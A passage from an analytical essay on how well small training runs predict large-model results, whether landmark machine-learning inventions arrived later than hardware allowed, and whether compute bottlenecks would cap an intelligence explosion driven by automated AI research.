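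*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that Kaplan's rule needs 1.75 times as much compute as DeepMind's to reach the same loss at GPT-2's scale, and four times as much at PaLM's. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient in the range Kaplan tested and diverge only beyond it. Comparing losses within that range would therefore have done little to expose the mistake in Kaplan's rule.

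Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the error with more than 900 training runs. They started from a set-up like Kaplan's, which gave an even higher exponent before the adjustment that Kaplan had made for batch size, and changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the set-up | Exponent | Growth in parameters for 10 times the compute |
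|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 6.8-fold |
| Count the computation in the final layer | 0.71 | 5.1-fold |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 4.0-fold |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 | 3.7-fold |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 3.1-fold |

Kaplan's compute count left out the final layer, which turns the model's signals into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The omission makes little difference for a large model but leaves out up to 90 percent of the arithmetic in the smallest ones. Kaplan's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than some small models should ideally have trained in total. The batches were also so large that the small models took only a few hundred steps. The learning-rate schedule, which DeepMind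 had blamed, turned out to matter little.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion with much less compute. They trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary tables, as Kaplan had. The largest of these runs took about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 can do in 36 seconds.

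Small runs also gave the right answer for large models. Porian and colleagues fitted their corrected law to runs of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. For Chinchilla's compute budget, 23,000 times larger, the law predicted a model size within 15 percent of the one DeepMind used. But Porian and colleagues already knew the answer, which makes it much easier to tell which details need correcting. All the problems they found fade as models grow, so a team with more compute could have avoided the error without noticing its causes.

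### GPT-4's loss and the settings of large models

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted

L = a × C^b + c

Here C is the training compute and c is the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the team used this curve to predict its final loss on OpenAI's own code, and the prediction was very accurate. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest of the smaller runs could have used up to 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 200 times the limit for a small-scale experiment.

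Predicting what the model could do was harder. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

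OpenAI developed training methods that behave predictably across scales because tuning GPT-4 itself wasn't feasible. A new method may not scale as predictably. Short reinforcement-learning runs can rank methods in the wrong order, and two studies of mixture-of-experts models forecast opposite trends.

Researchers also use small models to find settings for large ones. In 2021 Greg Yang and colleagues introduced maximal update parametrization, which adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate to its width. The Adam optimizer, for example, changes every weight by about the same amount in a step. In a layer with 1,024 inputs instead of 256, each output is the sum of four times as many terms, so the same step can change the output four times as much. Dividing the learning rate by four cancels this increase. With that adjustment, a rate tuned on the narrow model should also suit the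 wide one.

Another approach is to fit a formula for the best settings. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate in models of 5 to 108 million parameters, then used the trend to choose settings for a model with 901 million. They trained the larger model once, with about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, and its loss matched their scaling law's prediction. They later calculated that a search using 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP would have led to similar settings. A wrong formula can distort a comparison between training methods, which may be why Muon's gain over AdamW seemed to shrink with scale in some studies.

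Small models can also reproduce some of the training failures seen in large models. In 2023, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues studied two such failures, in which attention scores or output scores grow out of control. They produced both in small models by raising the learning rate, and the remedies that worked in large models worked there too. Zhao and colleagues trained HybridNorm at only one learning rate, so it is unclear whether testing higher learning rates at 1.2 billion parameters would have revealed its weakness.

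### How many settings to try

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), from Meta and New York University, ran the most direct test of small-scale prediction. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they trained Llama-style models of 4 to 268 million parameters on 32 tokens per parameter. The smallest runs took about 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP and the largest 1.4 × 10^19, excluding extra training to lower the learning rate at the end, so nearly all of them were small-scale experiments.

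At each size they trained models with many random combinations of seven settings, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They fitted a scaling law to the best results from models of 4 to 34 million parameters and compared its predictions with the best results from the larger ones:

| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Too much noise to fit a law reliably |
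| 64 | A visible law, but inaccurate predictions |
| 256 | Accurate predictions |

Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. With 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Trying four combinations therefore gives a 28 percent chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73 percent chance with the larger one. After a brief search, the small models look worse than they are by amounts that depend on luck, so the plotted results don't fall on a smooth curve.

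Lourie and colleagues also estimated the effective number of settings, γ, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which changing the settings affects the loss near its best value. Ignoring random noise between runs, the expected gap between the best result found and the best possible one shrinks with the number of tries M as

gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

If a researcher tries 100 combinations when γ is 2, getting equally close would take about 14 tries when γ is 1 and about 860 when γ is 3. In the experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew.

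How Lourie and colleagues counted parameters made little difference to their predictions of the loss. The counting probably matters more for finding the best model size, which was the subject of the Kaplan dispute, and this may explain why their result seems to contradict Pearce and Song. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the prediction error by 98 percent.

Trying 256 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes takes about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, or two days on an H100 at normal efficiency. In practice it would take longer, because such small models leave much of the chip idle. This is practical for one idea, but 1,000 ideas would take the same chip nearly six years.

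Even a well-tuned law is accurate only over a limited range. The predictions held from 34 to 268 million parameters, a 64-fold increase in compute. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples, each with 128 runs at the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger scales. At very large scale, the parts of the formula that depend on parameters and data almost vanish, leaving only the irreducible loss. Small models' losses are too far above that level to estimate it accurately. Lourie and colleagues therefore warn against choosing whichever method has the lowest extrapolated loss. They put more trust in comparisons near the data and in signs such as how hard each method is to tune.

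Their approach also assumes that models trained on the same data with the same loss have the same abilities. Zhao and colleagues found two apparent exceptions. Two changes to attention raised the loss by only 2.4 and 3.0 percent but lowered benchmark scores by 16 and 6 percentage points. However, a loss increase of more than 2 percent is already a good reason to reject a method, so the loss alone is reason enough to reject both changes. A method that lowered the loss but made the model less capable would be a more serious problem. The assumption doesn't cover changes to the training data, so research on better data needs other tests.

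### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on a question that had taken the field about three years to settle. The original transformer of 2017 normalized the signal after each residual connection, an arrangement called post-norm:

output = Norm(x + F(x))

Pre-norm normalizes only the input to the layer's own computation:

output = x + F(Norm(x))

Pre-norm leaves the identity path unchanged through the whole network, while post-norm puts a normalization layer on it in every block. Post-norm transformers needed careful tuning, and in 2018 Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli switched to pre-norm to make training more stable. In a 2019 comparison, pre-norm did better in most cases, but post-norm did better for translation when there was plenty of training data. In 2020, Ruibin Xiong and colleagues largely settled the matter by showing mathematically that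 pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training. Pre-norm's advantage is clearest in deep models, which take more compute to test.

Lourie and colleagues trained both designs with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They tried 128 combinations of settings at each size for pre-norm. For post-norm, which was harder to tune, they tried about 512 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. The main runs took about 10^21 FLOP in total, the equivalent of a month on one H100.

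Pre-norm had lower loss than post-norm over the tested range and was easier to tune. As the models grew, good settings became much more common for pre-norm but only slightly more common for post-norm, where many combinations of settings still ended at the same mediocre loss.

If the fit assumes that both designs have the same irreducible loss, it predicts that pre-norm stays ahead in larger models. If the fit allows each design its own, it predicts that post-norm overtakes pre-norm somewhere beyond the tested sizes. Lourie and colleagues still recommend pre-norm, because it wins where the data are most reliable and because a design is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it. Their advice is sensible and agrees with later practice, but they already knew the accepted answer. In 2018, the same results would have supported pre-norm for the next, somewhat larger model, but would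 not have ruled out a reversal at much larger scale.

HybridNorm shows why such caution is useful. It uses post-norm in the feed-forward part of each layer, and it broke down at 3 billion parameters.

### The cost of bad ideas that pass

Weeding out the bad ideas that pass a small test takes a lot of compute. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 ideas work, half the rate Shazeer suggested, and that a small test passes 80 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones. Then 8 good ideas and 99 bad ones pass. Retesting each of these 107 ideas with 100 times as much compute would take as much compute as 10,700 small tests, more than ten times the first round. If a small test takes 10^18 FLOP, one H100 would need a month for the first round and ten months for the retests.

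A better small test makes the whole search much cheaper. This table gives costs in units of one original small test:

| Plan | Ideas in the final retest | Good ones among them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 107 | 8 | 11,700 |
| Wrongly passes 1% instead of 10%, at the same cost | 18 | 8 | 2,800 |
| Wrongly passes 1%, at five times the cost | 18 | 8 | 6,800 |
| Original test, then a round with 10 times the compute and the same error rates | 16 | 6 | 3,700 |

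The more accurate test would be worth using even if it took nearly ten times as much compute per idea. Catching every good idea would add only two retests, so almost all the compute goes to bad ideas that pass. The plan with an extra round uses little compute, but it misses about two more of the good ideas.

How to improve the test depends on why bad ideas pass. Repeated runs and a well-tuned baseline help when the apparent gain is due to chance or unfair tuning. If an idea helps small models but not large ones, it will pass the same test every time, but testing it at several sizes might show the gain shrinking. The extra round in the table works so well because the example assumes that an idea's luck in one round doesn't affect its luck in the next.

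The results of Narang and colleagues allow a rough check of these error rates. They recorded each variant's loss after an eighth of its training, or about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, averaged over five runs. At that point, 12 of the 51 variants were ahead of the ordinary transformer. Keeping only those 12 would have caught 10 of the 15 variants that finished ahead and wrongly passed 2 of the other 36, or 6 percent. The five missed variants all had final gains below 0.02, and all seven variants with final gains of at least 0.03 were among the 12.

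That is encouraging for small tests, but the models stayed the same size and the full runs were only eight times longer. Many of the variants were also so much worse than the ordinary transformer that any test would have shown it. Error rates are harder to measure over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, because developers have little reason to train rejected ideas at that scale. Good ideas that they wrongly reject after small tests therefore mostly go unnoticed.

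## Whether the ideas came later than the hardware allowed

A small experiment can identify a good idea only after somebody has had it. If researchers could have run an invention's decisive experiment many years before anyone proposed the invention, the field lacked the idea. If the idea appeared about as soon as the experiment became feasible, compute was probably the limit. A month of machine time is a reasonable cutoff for "feasible", since few people would wait longer for a run that might fail.

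### Famous experiments on old machines

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of equations. In TOP500 (1995), the 100th machine belonged to a computing centre for Munich's universities and did 12.5 billion operations a second. Each of its 70 processors, a type that IBM also sold in workstations, did about 180 million. Ten years later the 100th machine did 4 trillion, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005). In 2012 the last machine on the list did 76.5 trillion, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2012).

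The 2005 workstation in the table is a dual-core PC running at 40 percent of its peak speed. The 2012 one is the computer that trained AlexNet. That training run took about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP, based on a count of operations, so the computer's two graphics cards together did about a trillion operations a second.

| Machine | Operations per second | Adam, 2014 (3 × 10^14 FLOP) | Residual connections, 2015 (1.6 × 10^16) | AlexNet, 2012 (4.6 × 10^17) | Smaller transformer, 2017 (10^18) |
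|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 workstation | 1.8 × 10^8 | 19 days | 2.8 years | 81 years | 180 years |
| 1995 supercomputer | 1.25 × 10^10 | 7 hours | 15 days | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2005 workstation | 10^10 | 8 hours | 19 days | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 2005 supercomputer | 4 × 10^12 | 75 seconds | 67 minutes | 32 hours | 3 days |
| 2012 workstation | 10^12 | 5 minutes | 4 hours | 5 days | 12 days |
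| 2012 supercomputer | 7.65 × 10^13 | 4 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours |

The supercomputer times are optimistic, because small networks are hard to divide among many processors. Even so, three of the four ideas seem to have come later than the hardware allowed. A workstation could have run the Adam comparison 19 years before Kingma and Ba did, and a PC could have run the residual comparison ten years early. The transformer was feasible on a workstation five years early. The fourth, AlexNet, arrived about when a workstation could first train it.

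Researchers were also using far less compute than they could have. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, the trend in training compute for notable systems had reached only about 2 × 10^14 FLOP by 2010, which a 2005 PC could do in under six hours. Until then, training compute had doubled about every 21 months, roughly as fast as chips improved. Afterwards it doubled about every six months, much faster than chips improved, so researchers must have chosen to spend more on each run.

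### The 1989 digit recognizer, 33 years later

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, repeated the experiment in 2022 on a laptop, where it took 90 seconds. The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to replace them. Then he added modern methods one after another while keeping the network about the same size:

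| Version | Error on new digits |
|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rerun | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function and AdamW | 3.59% |
| Also shifting the images by up to one pixel | 2.19% |
| Also dropout and AlexNet's type of neuron | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with 50,000 images | 2.74% |
| Modern methods with 50,000 images | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60 percent of the errors. They made training take nearly four times as long, which would have been almost 12 days on the Sun workstation. LeCun's team could have waited that long, so the field lacked the ideas for these gains rather than the hardware.

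More data alone removed a third of the errors. But Karpathy also made more passes through the larger dataset, so this version took 30 times as much computation as the original. Training would have taken three months on the Sun workstation, and somebody would first have had to label another 43,000 digits.

The landmark inventions contributed little. AdamW helped slightly, and a miniature transformer did worse than the convolutional network. Karpathy thinks residual connections and normalization layers matter only in much larger models. He also thinks that if he had been working in 1989, he would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

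He is mostly right, though for residual connections depth matters more than size. Highway networks with 100 narrow layers showed the effect on MNIST with at most about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. That much computation would have taken about 25 years at the Sun's speed but 13 days on a 1995 workstation. But nobody in 1995 had much reason to try 100 layers, because shallow networks recognized digits just as well.

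### AlexNet, the strongest case for compute

Convolutional networks and backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, both date from the 1980s or earlier. AlexNet used them to win the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that such networks had been "prohibitively expensive" to apply on a large scale to high-resolution images.

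AlexNet's timing fits when the tools and data it needed became available. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming graphics chips to do general calculations, in 2007, and Fei-Fei Li's team at Stanford completed ImageNet in 2009. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) describes how Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, adjusting and retraining it for about a year. The same work would have taken about a century on a 2005 PC, which was 100 times slower.

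Yet by these estimates a top-100 supercomputer in 2005 was four times as fast as Krizhevsky's home computer. A laboratory with one could have run his year of experiments in three months, but it would have had no suitable training data. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, labelled image datasets had until recently contained only tens of thousands of pictures. Even graphics chips weren't enough to win people over without a big dataset. Hsu notes that DanNet, a network that Dan Cireşan and others trained on graphics chips, won four image contests in 2011, but on smaller datasets, and the field hardly reacted.

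A dataset like ImageNet was missing partly because few researchers saw the value of building one. A mentor told Fei-Fei Li in 2007 that she had taken the project "way too far", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said later. AlexNet also depended on some recent ideas, including dropout.

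MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that compute was nevertheless the binding constraint. Large text datasets needed the internet and millions of people with cheap computers, and algorithmic ideas might have matured sooner if researchers had had more hardware to experiment on. MIT FutureTech adds that more money alone wouldn't have removed the constraint for early researchers, because the hardware was too inefficient.

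Hardware clearly limited how early large language models could be trained. BlueGene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, would have needed 36 years to train GPT-3. The hardware explanation is less convincing for the founding experiments in the table, because most of them would have fitted on machines that already existed.

### Ideas that depend on other ideas

Most of these inventions depended on others, but the timing test assumes that someone could have proposed each one on its own. Residual connections solved a problem that people noticed only once they were training very deep networks, and the plain networks they were compared with relied on batch normalization, which was less than a year old. The transformer combined attention and Adam from 2014, residual connections from 2015 and layer normalization from 2016, and it appeared within a year of the last of these.

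Much of the transformer's delay came from the delays of its ingredients, which the table already counts, so the long delays in the table aren't separate failures to think of an idea.

The inventions also came close together. Greydanus traces five of them to small experiments on digits. MNIST had been available since 1998, but four of the five, all except convolutional networks, date from 2012 to 2014. It is unlikely that four unrelated ideas were each hard to find for 14 years and then became easy within about two, unless something they shared had changed. That could be cheap graphics chips or the many researchers who joined the field after AlexNet. The two are hard to separate because AlexNet's success owed a lot to the chips.

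Near-simultaneous discoveries are consistent with this. Highway and residual networks appeared seven months apart, and several teams devised grouped-query attention in the same year. When several groups find an idea at almost the same time, its prerequisites have probably only just become available, but those prerequisites can be chips, data or earlier ideas.

Other ideas came long before anyone could use them. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and the 1980s. In Munich in 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber described "fast weight programmers", in which one network learns to change the weights of another. *Five Months in Munich*, by the blogger akmaier, cites a 2021 paper showing that one version is mathematically equivalent to a simplified, linear form of self-attention.

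That equivalence took 30 years to notice, so it would be a stretch to say the transformer was available in 1991. But the case suggests that having an idea early isn't enough without the hardware to use it. In 1995, the Munich supercomputer in the table would have taken two and a half years to train the smaller transformer.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then at Google, uses "hardware lottery" to describe an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which were held back for decades because ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices. Graphics chips, designed for games and films, did this well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

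An operation on an unsuitable chip is less useful, but the hardware table already allows for most of this problem because its speeds come from the TOP500 test, which consists mostly of matrix arithmetic. The old supercomputers could do the calculations, but they were expensive, and few people who worked on neural networks could have had one to themselves for weeks.

Software is a bigger omission from the table. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Hooker dates the first convenient language for neural networks to 1992 and Torch, an early deep learning library, to 2002. The 19 days for Adam on a 1995 workstation don't include the weeks of programming needed beforehand.

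Hardware also affects which ideas seem worth pursuing. One of the transformer's main attractions was that it could be trained in parallel. A 1995 workstation did its operations more or less one at a time, so having to process text in order would have been little disadvantage for an LSTM. A researcher using one had less reason to get rid of recurrence, even though the transformer would still have saved computation.

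Some good ideas may still be failing because they don't suit current hardware. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips. We can't tell from the successful ideas how many better ones failed for this reason, and she acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

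### Why the search looks cheap afterwards

Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes a hobby project that trains a transformer on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. The project's page, *ATTN 11*, calls the transformer "a fairly modest extension of a basic neural network". The project's model has one layer and learns to reverse a string of digits. According to a summary on daily.dev, it learned this in 350 training steps, which took five and a half minutes on a real PDP-11 with 32 kilobytes of memory.

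The PDP-11 code does not show that someone could have invented the transformer in the 1970s, because its developer already knew the design and had first worked out the details in a modern programming framework. Reversing digits would also have convinced nobody, since a few lines of ordinary code can do it. Gwern's essay *You Could Have Invented Transformers* derives the design in logical steps, but openly presents this as an imaginary history and says the real one took "a huge amount of trial-and-error".

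The blogger Dynomight asks why nobody built GPT-2 in 2005. If civilization collapsed and people rebuilt the technology of 2005, remembering only that 10^21 FLOP and a lot of text produce a useful language model, Dynomight thinks they would probably build one sooner than we did. BlueGene/L, the world's fastest computer in 2005, could have done that much computation in 41 days at its TOP500 speed. But nobody then had a good reason to reserve it for six weeks to train a language model. The reason came later, as cheaper compute let people try models that needed more of it and the results encouraged others.

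The hardware table has the same bias, because it gives the time for the experiment that worked. If one idea in 50 succeeds, which is Shazeer's 2 percent for a brilliant researcher's surest idea, an inventor should expect to make about 50 attempts. This table estimates when a single machine could first have done one run, or 50 runs, in a month. The dates come from interpolating between the workstations above and the machine with eight P100 chips that trained the first transformers:

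| Invention | One run in a month | 50 runs in a month | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Before 1995 | About 2004 | 2014 |
| Residual connections | About 2004 | About 2010 | 2015 |
| AlexNet | About 2009 | About 2014 | 2012 |
| Transformer | About 2011 | About 2016 | 2017 |

Allowing for failed attempts cuts the delay to about ten years for Adam, five for residual connections and one for the transformer. AlexNet came out before its estimated date, which fits with the year Krizhevsky spent on it. These dates are rough. Researchers can stop many bad runs before they finish, which would make the dates earlier, while a success rate below 2 percent would make them later. Supercomputers would also have allowed an earlier search. The 2005 machine could have trained the smaller transformer 50 times in five months, if its owners had been willing to spend that long on an idea with a 2 percent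 chance of working.

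## What the cases imply for progress limited by ideas or by compute

If only one idea in 50 works, a field can speed up by trying more ideas or by choosing them better. AI systems may soon help with both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems do expert-level research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These systems would find better algorithms, which would make the next systems better researchers, and so on. If this loop produced years of progress in months, Chan and colleagues would call it an intelligence explosion.

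Such an explosion would need no new hardware if researchers could find large advances with a fixed stock of chips. But the new researchers would have to share those chips. If every advance takes large experiments, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

### Many researchers, the same chips

Economists use production functions to calculate output from inputs. Tom Davidson of Forethought applies a standard one to AI research:

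Y = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, and L is the amount of research labor, human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight a is 0.5, and r measures how easily labor can replace compute.

Suppose r is −0.2 and labor grows without limit while compute stays at 1. Then L^−0.2 shrinks toward zero, and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. Progress could never be more than 32 times as fast as today, no matter how many researchers there were or how clever they were. If r is 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which Greenblatt used, and there is no ceiling.

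| Research labor | Speed if r = −0.4 | Speed if r = −0.2 | Speed if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The −0.4 estimate comes from a study of labor and capital in US manufacturing. Estimates for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply a ceiling between 2 and 100.

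Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide to AI research because they come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also don't account for how clever or fast the workers are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

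Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganize around whatever is plentiful. Reorganizing takes people years, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems might do it in days or weeks. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips. There are also several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small runs or stopping bad runs early, and it is enough for one of them to avoid the bottleneck.

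His other argument is weaker because it depends on how much compute unlimited researchers could save, which the two sides dispute. Given everything such researchers could do to save compute, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, but he accepts that a skeptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

Davidson concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the difference hardly matters in the early stages. But the table shows a threefold difference by the time labor has grown 1,000-fold. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defines an explosion as software progress equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute in under a year, without more hardware.

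### When there is no ceiling

Even without a ceiling, progress could fade because ideas get harder to find. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured this by the returns to research. If doubling the total research effort to date doubles the efficiency of AI software, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. Once AI systems do all the research, progress speeds up if the returns are above 1 and fades if they are below.

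According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to research in three areas of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else became a constraint, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But this calculation treats labor as the only input. Ho and Whitfill also tried r = 0 with a weight of two thirds on compute. Doubling labor alone then increases research effort by only 26 percent, so the returns fall to a third of their former value, or about 0.4 to 0.6.

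Faster software progress would raise these numbers. In another calculation, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's spending and staff numbers and assumed that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year. That gives returns of about 0.95, or 0.3 after allowing for compute. Ho has since written for Epoch AI that his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. A tenfold rate would raise the returns after allowing for compute to about 0.7, and they would exceed 1 only if the rate were more than 30-fold a year.

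Ho also points out that these models leave out the compute used for training. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from using a few scale-dependent inventions at ever larger scale. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would lose that source of progress. Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold software gain in a year, which is within Davidson's range.

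### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labor replaces compute in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. In Davidson's formula, this elasticity equals 1/(1 − r), so there is a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1.

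Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labor could easily replace compute and that limited compute would put no ceiling on progress. They then assumed that research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and counted how many of those each laboratory could run. This lowered the estimate to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

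The answer depends on whether the input is measured in units of compute or in frontier-sized experiments, because their prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and the laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But the largest runs grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. On this view, the laboratories spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't replace it.

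The second estimate is much less reliable. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, which makes it very hard to tell how laboratories respond to the price. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. Even the 2024 ratio seems uncertain, because Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent much more on research that year.

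### Where the inventions fit

Whitfill and Wu's model includes a number, x, for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment with a thousandth of the largest run's compute is good enough, x is 1,000, and a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments as it could at full scale. They show that x doesn't affect their conclusions if it stays constant. But if AI researchers got better at extrapolating, x would rise, and the same chips would support more useful experiments.

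The historical cases suggest that an invention can be found with much smaller experiments than are needed to validate it. Residual connections showed their benefit with 1/1,700 of the compute used in their inventors' largest run. By contrast, hyper-connections looked stable in models with a billion parameters but failed at 27 billion. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, describing many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Discovery therefore resembles the first of Whitfill and Wu's models, while validation is closer to the second.

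A single production function hides this difference. Suppose, for illustration, that large-scale validation takes a tenth of the time needed for an advance and can't be shortened. Even if AI systems did everything else instantly, progress would be at most ten times faster.

Researchers can also reduce the amount of validation they need. Porian and colleagues, for example, substituted labor for compute when they corrected Kaplan's scaling law by carefully analyzing fairly small runs. The strict version of the near-frontier model also fits poorly with published development costs, which have grown more slowly than the largest runs.

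### Giving researchers different budgets

Ho and Whitfill think existing data can't settle the matter, so they propose experiments that give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. Random assignment would remove a problem in the historical record, where the best-funded laboratories also tend to attract the best researchers.

The budgets would have to differ a lot. In Davidson's formula, cutting compute to a tenth slows progress 3.2-fold if r is 0, 3.6-fold if r is −0.2 and 4.1-fold if r is −0.4. Differences that small would be hard to detect among researchers of varying skill. Cutting compute to a thousandth slows progress 32-fold, 96-fold and 206-fold respectively. Those differences would be much easier to detect, though the slowest groups might not discover anything during the experiment.

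A pilot shows that part of the design is practical. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. METR, which evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Researchers could use the same method to vary the compute budget instead of the model.

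But a program's running time is easy to measure within a day, while the value of a new architecture may not be clear for years. Ho and Whitfill also acknowledge that testing whether a discovery works at frontier scale takes a frontier training run, which few organizations can afford.

### How much progress comes from data

The landmark inventions may account for less of recent progress than their fame suggests. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han compared improvements in training data with improvements in the model recipe, their term for the architecture, optimizer and settings. They took one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

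At 10^19 FLOP, better data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. The 2019 data was text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset was far larger, and its developers had trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. Changing both data and recipe gave a gain of about 15, well below the 44 expected from multiplying the two gains.

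Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on recipes mattered little. They think it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing training failures and saving memory, and a small run can't show that benefit. Better data may also help small models more than large ones, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. Their oldest recipe was GPT-2's, which already had attention, residual connections and layer normalization. The comparison therefore measures six years of refinements to the transformer and leaves out the inventions that made it possible.

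If data are as important as this suggests, progress may depend less on rare ideas. Greenblatt commented that automated researchers could find many improvements to data simply by training models on different text and comparing the results. That would still use compute. Good text could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

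### Can AI systems find a new method?

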